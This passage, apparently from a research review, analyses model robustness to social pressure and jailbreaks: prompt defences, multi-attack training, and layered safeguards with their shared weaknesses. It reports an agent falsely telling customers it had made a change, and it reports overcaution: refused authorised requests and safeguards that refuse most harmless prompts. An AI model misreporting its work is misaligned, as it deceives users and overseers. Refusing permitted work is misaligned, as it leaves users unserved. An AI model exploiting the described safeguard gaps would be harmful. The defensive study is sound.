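It is hard to find an experiment that trains a model against one type of social pressure, such as authority, and tests it on another, such as consensus. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) trains against authority at three strengths, with users who claim to be a student, an experienced economist or a Nobel laureate. Each user gives the same opinion on a policy, once with a text that supports the opinion and once with a text that contradicts it.

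This design could teach a model to follow the evidence and disregard the user's rank, which is better than ignoring everything the user says. But all three strengths of pressure rely on who the user claims to be. A model that learned to resist a user claiming to be a Nobel laureate might still give way to one who says that most people disagree with it.

If Gautam and colleagues' explanation is right, resistance to authority should transfer to consensus, because a model should keep its answer under either pressure when no evidence comes with it. Some correlations across models also suggest that certain weaknesses share a cause. *Benchmarking and Mitigating Sycophancy in Medical Vision Language Models* found that models which yielded to prompts about ethics also tended to yield to prompts that cast doubt on their technical abilities (a correlation of 0.80). However, even when two weaknesses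 occur together, a defence against one may not affect the other.

In Huang and Zhang's experiment, the models that yielded most to stated opinions were not especially likely to yield when a user simply said that an answer was wrong. This is a reason to expect defences to transfer less between the two kinds of pressure. Irpan and colleagues and Han and colleagues used only stated opinions in their sycophancy training, so it may leave models vulnerable to simple disagreement. Jain and colleagues also found that flattery and claims of group agreement mainly shifted different internal directions in Gemma 2 9B.

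The timing of the pressure may also limit transfer. In these training sets, the user's opinion appears in the same message as the question, but in many of the tests described earlier, the user objects only after the model has answered. Yao and colleagues found that a model's initial preference for its answer protected that answer much less at this later stage. Training on opinions that come with the question may therefore give little protection against later objections.

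### Instructions that work against several pressures

Some defences require no training. Pokharel and Agrawal repeated their pressure tests, adding one of four instructions each time. The first told the model to answer from what it knew and not to change its answer just because someone disagreed. Two others asked for a few sentences of reasoning before the answer, one in the language of the conversation and the other in English.

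The fourth instruction, called third-person framing, was meant to make the model judge its answer from the outside. It told the model that others thought the answer might be wrong and asked it to reconsider. That is closer to peer pressure than to a defence, and it raised Llama 3.1 8B's flip rate on Global-MMLU by 13.5 percentage points. The result is weak evidence about whether a better version of third-person framing would help.

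The next table shows how much the rate at which models changed their answers rose or fell on average, in percentage points, for each of the four types of outcome that Pokharel and Agrawal distinguish. Negative figures mean that models changed their answers less often.

| Outcome without the defence | Hold firm | Third-person framing | Reason step by step | Reason in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
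| Right answer, changed (true sycophancy) | −14.5 | −3.9 | −30.7 | −31.1 |
| Wrong answer, changed (uninformed deference) | −12.1 | −7.4 | −23.2 | −23.2 |
| Right answer, kept (robust) | −7.8 | −6.6 | −17.7 | −19.1 |
| Wrong answer, kept (honest uncertainty) | −8.6 | +7.0 | −13.3 | −14.5 |

The two reasoning instructions worked best for every type of outcome, and they helped most when the model had given up a right answer. Choosing the best instruction for each type reduced the flip rate by at most 0.4 points more than using one instruction for all of them, so knowing the type of failure made almost no difference to the choice of defence.

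The individual rows are harder to interpret. By definition, the model kept its answer in a "robust" trial, so there was no change to prevent and a fall of 19.1 points is impossible. Pokharel and Agrawal must have grouped the trials differently for this comparison. Some of the improvement in the first row may also be due to chance, since trials selected because the model changed its answer would probably show fewer changes when repeated.

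Telling the model to hold firm reduced the flip rate by 13 to 26 points for Qwen 2.5 7B and by 14 to 16 points for GPT-5.4 mini. For Llama, it raised the rate by 3.5 points on one dataset and lowered it by 4.0 on the other. Asking for reasoning in English reduced the flip rate by 16 to 34 points for all three models on both datasets.

The published results for the defences combine the four types of pressure, but they still show that some of the protection was broad. Each type had the same number of trials, so none can have a flip rate above four times the average. On TruthfulQA, the instruction to reason in English reduced GPT-5.4 mini's average from 21.4% to 3.2%, so no single type can still have had a rate above about 13%. Without the instruction, even the least effective type had a rate of 13.4%. The instruction must therefore have reduced all four rates, including the one for flat contradiction,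 GPT-5.4 mini's particular weakness.

The same reasoning shows that every rate fell for Qwen on Global-MMLU. The average across the four pressures fell to 8.4%, so no single rate can have been much above 34%, and the lowest had previously been 38.6%. For the other combinations of model and dataset, the limit is too high to show this.

Reasoning in English may have helped partly because it improved the model's answers. Without pressure, it raised GPT-5.4 mini's accuracy on Global-MMLU from 79.5% to 87.8%. But accuracy on TruthfulQA fell slightly, from 77.0% to 76.2%, so better answers can't explain the protection there.

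Pokharel and Agrawal note that models might respond differently to pressures that name a wrong answer, which theirs did not.

### A defence that may not suit every model

If a few sentences of reasoning help models resist pressure, reasoning at length might help more. Li and colleagues compared nine models that always reason at length with GPT-4o, which answers directly, using a consistency score that penalises early failures more heavily than late ones. Eight of the nine scored significantly higher than GPT-4o, although the differences were fairly small. The exception was Claude 4.5, whose accuracy under pressure averaged 86.3%, compared with 91.3% for GPT-4o. The models also differ in age and training, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

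Li and colleagues also tested a defence that had worked well on standard models in their earlier research. Confidence-Aware Response Generation (CARG) calculates a confidence score for each of the model's answers and adds it to the conversation history, where it can influence the next reply. It is meant to help the model keep answers it has good reason to trust.

On reasoning models, they found no benefit. The table shows GPT-5.1's average accuracy over the eight follow-up messages with different versions of the defence.

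| Confidence score added to the conversation | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 98.50% |
| Based on the whole response | 98.39% |
| Based on the answer only | 98.29% |
| Random number | 98.88% |

A random number gave the best result. The differences are probably too small to need an explanation, though Li and colleagues attribute the result partly to the act of adding a score, whatever its value. GPT-5.1's baseline without any defence was 98.50%, but elsewhere in the paper it scores 98.92%, also without a defence. That gap is larger than the one between the random version and the baseline. Even a perfect defence could have added only 1.5 points to the baseline.

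Li and colleagues argue that CARG failed because reasoning models are overconfident. The models' confidence scores clustered around 93.5% and were barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones (0.57, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). They suggest that a long chain of reasoning makes the model more confident in its answer.

The way they calculated confidence may explain the clustering. The answer-only score is the geometric mean of the probabilities of five pieces of text: "The", "correct", "answer", a colon, and the letter of the chosen option. The first four are a fixed formula, so their probabilities are presumably close to 1. If the model gives its chosen letter a probability *p*, the score is then about

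confidence ≈ *p*^(1/5)

A model that was only 70% sure of its answer would score 93%, and a blind guess among four options (25% probability) would score 76%. These figures closely match the scores Li and colleagues report, which range from 75% to 100% with a mean of 93.5%. The models may therefore have been much less confident than the scores suggest.

The formula keeps the scores in the same order, so it doesn't explain why they were so poor at separating right answers from wrong ones. Li and colleagues also report that the least confident third of correct answers flipped most often (9.3%, compared with 6.2% for the most confident third). But each third contained only 193 answers, and the difference among the three groups could easily be due to chance (*p* ≈ 0.46).

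CARG may still be the wrong defence for reasoning models, but testing it on GPT-5.1 can't establish that, because GPT-5.1 rarely flipped even without a defence. Claude 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1 were the two least stable models, so a defence would have far more room to improve their results.

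## Can one model be robust to several kinds of attack at once?

One model can resist several kinds of attack at once, and some have resisted every kind in a particular test. Researchers have trained image classifiers to withstand several types of attack, though these classifiers usually resist each type less well than ones trained specifically against it. But language models that pass one test often fail another, and resisting a fixed set of attacks doesn't prove that a model is robust in general. The hardest conflicts arise when two situations look alike but call for opposite responses. For example, one user may insist on a wrong answer while another correctly points out a mistake.

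### The question in image classification

Researchers first made this question precise for image classifiers, which are programs that label pictures. An attacker alters a picture slightly so that the program mislabels it, and the types of attack differ in which changes are allowed. An ℓ∞ ("L-infinity") attack can change every pixel, but each only by a small amount. An ℓ1 attack is limited in its total change, so it can change a few pixels a lot. Other attacks rotate or shift the whole picture.

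By 2019, researchers could defend a classifier against any one of these types of attack, but the defence often failed against the others and sometimes made the classifier more vulnerable to them. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that this trade-off is unavoidable in a simple statistical model.

In their model, each example has a true label *y*, either +1 or −1. The classifier sees one strong clue and a large number *d* of weak ones:

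*x*₀ = *y* with probability *p*, and −*y* otherwise

*x*₁, …, *x*_d = *yη* + random noise with a standard deviation of 1

Because *η* is small, a single weak clue barely helps predict the label, but many together can be very reliable. Suppose there are 10,000 weak clues and *η* is 0.03. Their sum then averages +300 when the label is +1 and −300 when it is −1, with a standard deviation of 100. A classifier that uses only the sign of the sum will be right about 99.9% of the time.

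The ℓ∞ attacker may change every clue by up to 2*η*, or 0.06. This can move the sum of the weak clues by 600, from +300 to −300, but it can't reverse the strong clue. The ℓ1 attacker may make a total change of 2, which is enough to reverse the strong clue but moves the sum by at most 2. A classifier that relies on the strong clue therefore resists only the ℓ∞ attack, and one that relies on the sum resists only the ℓ1 attack.

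A cleverer combination of clues doesn't help. If the label is +1 and the ℓ1 attacker reverses the strong clue, the strong clue usually points to −1 and the weak ones to +1. If the label is −1 and the ℓ∞ attacker raises every weak clue by 0.06, the inputs have exactly the same statistics, so any answer that is right in one case is wrong in the other. The classifier's average error rate over the two attack types is therefore at least 50%, no better than if it gave the same label every time. Tramèr and Boneh proved a nearly identical result for ℓ∞ attacks and small rotations.

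Results on real pictures were less extreme. Tramèr and Boneh used adversarial training, which attacks the classifier during training and teaches it to label the altered pictures correctly. They extended it to several attack types in two ways. For each picture, the "max" version trains on the attack that increases the classifier's error most, and the "avg" version trains on all the attacks.

On CIFAR10, a standard set of small colour photographs, a classifier trained only against ℓ∞ attacks labelled 71.0% of pictures correctly under those attacks, and one trained only against ℓ1 attacks scored 66.2% under ℓ1. A single classifier that matched both scores could label at most 66.2% of pictures correctly under both types of attack. The "max" classifier scored 61.1% under both types and the "avg" classifier 59.4%, compared with 16.4% for the one trained only against ℓ∞. In most of the experiments,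 robustness to several types added 5 to 10 percentage points of error.

The results also suggest that some pictures are easy to protect and others are hard, whatever the attack. The "max" classifier's accuracy averaged 64.1% over the two attack types, only 3 points above its accuracy when the attacker could choose between them. This implies that about 61% of pictures withstood both types, 33% withstood neither, and 6% withstood only one. For ℓ∞ attacks and rotations, the same calculation implies that 13% withstood only one. Tramèr and Boneh concluded that most pictures were robust either to all the attack types or to none.

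Their experiments show that testers can overestimate robustness if they only use attacks that follow the classifier's gradient, which measures how small changes to the input affect its errors. On a set of handwritten digits, classifiers trained against three attack types seemed to resist gradient-based ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks (ℓ2 limits the sum of the squared changes), but training had only hidden the gradient. Accuracy fell to about 52% under attacks that didn't need it.

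The other warning is that a model can be less robust to a mixture of attacks than to the same kinds of attack used separately. A classifier that withstood both ℓ∞ attacks and rotations on 65.7% of photographs classified only 56.0% correctly when the attacker combined a weaker version of each. On the digits, the same kind of mixture reduced accuracy from 83.8% to 62.6%.

Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, reduced this drawback by changing how they built the training attacks. Earlier methods completed one attack of each type before comparing or combining them. Maini and colleagues built a single attack in small steps, at each step choosing the type of change that most increased the classifier's error. The table shows accuracy under attack on CIFAR10, in per cent. The last column gives the percentage of pictures classified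 correctly under all three types of attack.

| Training | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 50.7 | 57.3 | 16.0 | 15.6 |
| ℓ2 only | 28.3 | 61.6 | 46.6 | 27.5 |
| "Max" | 44.9 | 61.7 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
| "Avg" | 42.5 | 65.0 | 54.0 | 40.6 |
| Step-by-step combination | 48.0 | 64.3 | 53.0 | 47.0 |

The step-by-step method lost less than 3 points of ℓ∞ accuracy compared with specialised training, and it tripled the share of pictures that withstood all three types of attack. With this method, 48.0% of pictures withstood ℓ∞ attacks, and almost all of those (47.0% of the total) also withstood the other two types. On the handwritten digits, the method scored 58.4% against all three types, compared with 42.1% for the best simpler method.

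Some cost remained. Without any attack, the step-by-step classifier labelled 81.1% of photographs correctly, compared with 90.2% for the one trained only against ℓ2. The two simpler methods were also unreliable, since "max" beat "avg" on the digits and lost to it on the photographs. (The 47.0% here isn't comparable with the 61.1% in Tramèr and Boneh's experiment, because the attack types and permitted changes were different.)

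### When similar situations call for opposite responses

The proof assumes data in which each attack can corrupt exactly the clues that the other leaves intact. Nobody has shown that social pressures work this way, so the proof doesn't establish that a language model must choose between resisting authority and resisting consensus. When neither pressure comes with evidence, the model should respond to both in the same way, so resisting one needn't conflict with resisting the other.

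The reasoning behind the proof does carry over. A conflict is unavoidable if a model can't distinguish two situations that call for opposite responses. Staying engaged with a frustrated user and refusing a dangerous request may conflict in this way. The Gemma model that Gautam and colleagues trained to stay calm became easier to jailbreak. A more common conflict is between resisting manipulation and accepting a valid correction, because a user who is wrong and a user who is right can send the same message.

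As before, *F* is the share of right answers that a model abandons under pressure, and *H* is the share of wrong answers that it corrects. If users are right half the time, the model's error rate is

½[*F* + (1 − *H*)]

A model that can't tell the two kinds of user apart will yield to both equally often, so *H* equals *F* and the error rate is 50%. This is the same limit as in Tramèr and Boneh's proof. To do better, the model needs a way to separate the two cases, such as working through the question again.

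Basta and colleagues measured how well models do this with the *d*′ score described earlier, which is 0 for a model that yields equally often to right and wrong users. They pair it with a measure of bias, which uses the same *z*:

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

A positive *c* means the model tends to keep its answer, and a negative *c* means it tends to change it. A model that never changes its answer has *F* = *H* = 0. Since *z*(0) is infinite, the researchers add half a case to each count and one to each total. With 150 questions in each set, both rates become 0.5/151, or about 0.3%, which gives *d*′ = 0 and *c* = 2.71. This model would get a perfect score on a test of manipulation alone, even though it never accepts a valid correction.

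To improve discrimination, Basta and colleagues also tested an instruction to recheck the answer when a user insists or claims expertise, and to change it only if the recheck supports the change. The table shows results when the user claimed expertise. The last column is the percentage of good responses if users are right half the time, which is 100% minus the error rate above.

| Model | Right answers abandoned (%) | Wrong answers corrected (%) | *d*′ | *c* | Good responses (%) |
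|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never changes its answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.71 | 50 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.7 | 60.8 | 1.75 | 0.60 | 77 |
| GPT-6 Luna, with instruction | 0.7 | 31.9 | 1.86 | 1.40 | 66 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 62.0 | 87.6 | 0.84 | −0.72 | 63 |
| Ministral 3 3B, with instruction | 78.0 | 86.7 | 0.33 | −0.93 | 54 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97.3 | 98.6 | 0.23 | −2.00 | 51 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, with instruction | 10.7 | 38.0 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 64 |
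| Always accepts the user's answer | 100 | 100 | 0 | −2.71 | 50 |

The instruction made GPT-6 Luna almost immune to false claims of expertise, but it also halved the share of wrong answers that the model corrected. A tester who counted only abandoned right answers would have recorded a clear improvement. Llama benefited more, but it had yielded so often without the instruction that its *d*′ in that condition is unreliable. Basta and colleagues concluded that the instruction mainly changed how readily models yielded, and that it improved discrimination only for Llama.

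If both kinds of error are equally serious, such an instruction helps GPT-6 Luna only when more than about 83% of the users who claim expertise and disagree with the model are wrong. An accurate model could meet that threshold. About 90% of Luna's consistent answers in this study were right, so users who objected at random would be wrong about 90% of the time. But real users probably object more often when they notice a mistake. The comparison also uses different questions for right and wrong answers, and the questions a model gets wrong may be harder to recheck.

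Models did much better when they had something reliable to check. In another experiment, Basta and colleagues had the same seven models act as customer-support agents. The agents were allowed to change a customer's email address only if a system message confirmed the customer's identity. Simulated customers pressed for the change with claims of authority or consensus, citations, or repetition, in some cases with valid confirmation and in others without.

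Five of the seven models never made an unauthorised change in 960 conversations each, and they carried out at least 98% of authorised changes. One of them was Llama 3.3 70B, which had abandoned nearly all its right answers under pressure in the question-answering test. Refusing one customer didn't conflict with helping another here, because the system message told the agent which customer to refuse and which to help.

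The other two models failed in different ways. Ministral 3B made unauthorised changes in 36% of conversations with a claim of authority, but in at most 5% under any other pressure. Ministral 8B made unauthorised changes in only 1.3% of conversations, but it refused half of the authorised requests. In 20% of the conversations with valid confirmation, it told the customer that it had changed the address when it hadn't. Its low rate of unauthorised changes is therefore a poor measure of how well it would do the job.

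All the conversations followed one template with different names and account details. The results show that these models can obey an explicit signal under four kinds of pressure, but many real decisions don't come with such a signal.

### Training against many attack types together

The image experiments suggest two ways to train a language model for broad robustness. Developers could mix examples of every attack type, as in "avg" training, or find the attack that most affects the model on each question and train on that one, as in "max" training. Either way, the training data would also need counterexamples, such as valid corrections and harmless requests that look suspicious. Without them, the model could learn to ignore every correction or refuse anything that looks suspicious.

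There is little direct evidence on how well this would work. Most of the consistency-training experiments described earlier trained a model against one threat at a time, and their sycophancy data contained only wrong suggestions. Basta and colleagues cite earlier studies that trained models both to resist and to accept persuasion, but note that such studies report the two rates separately. A model that yields less to all advice will resist bad advice more often and accept good advice less often, so separate rates don't show whether it has become better at telling the two apart.

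The problems that appeared with images may also recur with language models. The computation needed for Tramèr and Boneh's training grew in proportion to the number of attack types. Their multi-attack classifiers reached 100% accuracy on the photographs used in training but only about 60% on new ones, which suggests they had partly memorised the examples. A language model could likewise learn to resist only particular phrases in each category of pressure.

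It may also be difficult to make a model equally robust to each kind of attack. Maini and colleagues found that simply combining attacks in training could leave a classifier much weaker against one type than another, and that the better way to combine them varied between datasets. Training on equal numbers of authority and consensus prompts may therefore not protect a model equally against both.

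### Layering separate safeguards

Developers can also leave the model as it is and surround it with safeguards, such as filters on what goes in and comes out. If one safeguard misses an attack, another may catch it. How much this helps depends on whether the safeguards miss the same attacks. If two safeguards let through shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the same set of prompts, the share that gets past both is

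*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

where *ρ* is the correlation between their failures. Two safeguards that each miss 20% of attacks will together miss 4% if their failures are unrelated, but 13.6% if the correlation is 0.6.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested seven safeguards with 100 harmful requests. Their main target was Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023. The safeguards were:

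- a guard model, which checks prompts and responses against a safety policy
- an added instruction that makes the target more inclined to refuse
- a vote over the target's responses to several slightly altered copies of the prompt
- a filter that blocks text the target finds improbable
- a filter that blocks unusual-looking text
- two probes, which look for signs of harmful requests in the target's activations, one at a middle layer and one at an early layer

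The table shows the success rates, in per cent, of three kinds of attack. In the first, the attacker added the same text to every request. In the second, a program searched through many versions of each prompt. In the third, a language model rewrote the request.

| Safeguard | Fixed added text | Automated search | Rewriting by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 74 | 22 |
| Guard model | 0 | 3 | 19 |
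| Refusal instruction | 13 | 75 | 7 |
| Vote over altered copies | 5 | 65 | 19 |
| Improbable-text filter | 0 | 72 | 24 |
| Unusual-text filter | 32 | 74 | 24 |
| Middle-layer probe | 29 | 73 | 21 |
| Early-layer probe | 32 | 75 | 21 |

Safeguards have vulnerability profiles of their own. The guard model was by far the best defence against automated search but hardly reduced the success of rewritten requests. The refusal instruction was the best defence against rewritten requests but did nothing against automated search. The improbable-text filter stopped every attack that used fixed added text and almost no others.

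Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that about 81% of rewriting attempts still failed against the guard model. But about 78% failed with no safeguard. The guard model may have helped more than this comparison suggests, because attacks on a safeguard started from the prompts found in the attack on the unprotected model and had more time to improve them. Comparing the columns also doesn't show which attack is stronger overall, because the automated search tried about 30 times as many prompts per request as the rewriting model did.

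To find out whether safeguards shared weaknesses, the researchers ran the automated search against each one separately and recorded which requests succeeded. They then correlated these records for all 21 pairs. Among the 15 pairs without the guard model, correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, which looks like a serious overlap.

However, the same attack produced a similar correlation without any safeguard. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran it three times on the unprotected model with different random starting points, and the correlation between runs averaged 0.62. Only five of the 21 pairs of safeguards exceeded this figure, none by more than 0.03. The estimates from the repeat runs differed by 0.09, so the study found no evidence that any pair shared more weaknesses than repeat runs on the unprotected model did.

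Differences between the requests explain much of the correlation. Some harmful requests succeed easily whatever the safeguard, just as some images are hard to defend against any attack. When the researchers adjusted for how often each request succeeded against the unprotected model, the average correlation among the 15 pairs fell from 0.59 to 0.17. The six pairs that included the guard model had correlations of at most 0.11, but this was because the guard model let through so few attacks that its results barely varied.

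These correlations show whether the same requests are vulnerable, but the formula above depends on whether two safeguards miss the same prompt. The researchers therefore also ran 800 attack prompts through every safeguard. Four of the seven safeguards left the target's response unchanged for at least 770 of the prompts, so their failures were almost perfectly correlated.

When combined, the six safeguards other than the guard model let through 57% of attacks, compared with 65% for the best of them alone. The researchers had predicted 47%, based on the requests that succeeded against all six separately. Adding the guard model reduced the rate to 2%, but the guard model alone let through 3%, a difference well within the range of chance.

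The safeguards helped only a little, and they made Vicuna refuse many more harmless requests. On 100 harmless requests designed to resemble the harmful ones, it refused 8% without safeguards, 26% with the guard model, and 83% with all seven safeguards. With all seven, it also refused 398 of another 400 harmless requests. A company could hardly use a system that refuses this often, no matter how few attacks got through.

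This is good evidence against judging a system by its number of safeguards, but it doesn't show that layering is generally useless. Four of the safeguards barely responded to the main attack, and a different selection might have worked better. The study also covered only single-message jailbreaks on two small, old models. On the second, Llama 2, the attack succeeded so rarely that the results were too unstable for a useful comparison, with correlations between repeat runs ranging from 0.17 to 0.50.

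Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *TeleAI-Safety*, assembled a larger collection of 29 defences and 19 attacks and compared the defences on Vicuna-7B. They found that how well a defence worked depended on the attack, and that some attacks bypassed particular defences. Two defences worked well against many of the attacks. One removes parts of the prompt and checks what remains, and the other shows the model examples of safe behaviour. Rephrasing the user's prompt and editing some of the model's layers each gave limited protection.

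The comparison is better evidence that defences have weak spots than of which defence to use today. Without any defence, Vicuna was easy to attack, with an average success rate of 51%. The results can also depend heavily on the judge. For one of the attacks, the success rates reported by 19 judges had a standard deviation of 34 percentage points.

### What a clean record can establish

Several models, including the five customer-support agents, have each withstood every type of pressure in one test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-3 mini never gave in to any of the five tactics in *SycoEval-EM*, and Claude Fable 5.1 never edited the forbidden test file in Zhang's experiment. GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS came close in Li and colleagues' test, with about 30 flips each across eight kinds of message.

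These records don't reliably predict how the models will do on other tests. In Chen and colleagues' jailbreak tests, attacks on Grok-3 mini succeeded 38% of the time on average, and the most effective one 76% of the time. GPT-5.1 rarely abandoned a correct answer, yet one of Fang and colleagues' jailbreaks succeeded against it 94% of the time. Keeping to a correct answer and recognising a disguised harmful request are separate skills.

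A test that finds no failures may have included few trials. *SycoEval-EM* used only 15 conversations per tactic, so the 95% confidence interval for Claude Sonnet 4.5's failure rate under any one tactic runs from 0% to about 22%. More trials would narrow that interval but would still cover only the tactics and situations in the test.

Adding a single attack type to a test can considerably change how robust a model appears. Chen and colleagues tested 14 models, and at least one attack succeeded 40% of the time or more against each of them. Claude 3.5 had the lowest average attack success rate, 11%. Its worst result, 40%, came from an attack the researchers developed themselves, which is adjusted over several turns. Without that attack, Claude 3.5's worst-case rate would have been 27%.

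A fixed test also leaves out attacks designed to beat a particular defence. Alotaibi and Ahmed note that these adaptive attacks have repeatedly broken defences that looked strong in fixed tests. Testing one kind of attack at a time can also miss weaknesses to combinations, as Tramèr and Boneh found when they mixed small rotations with ℓ∞ attacks.
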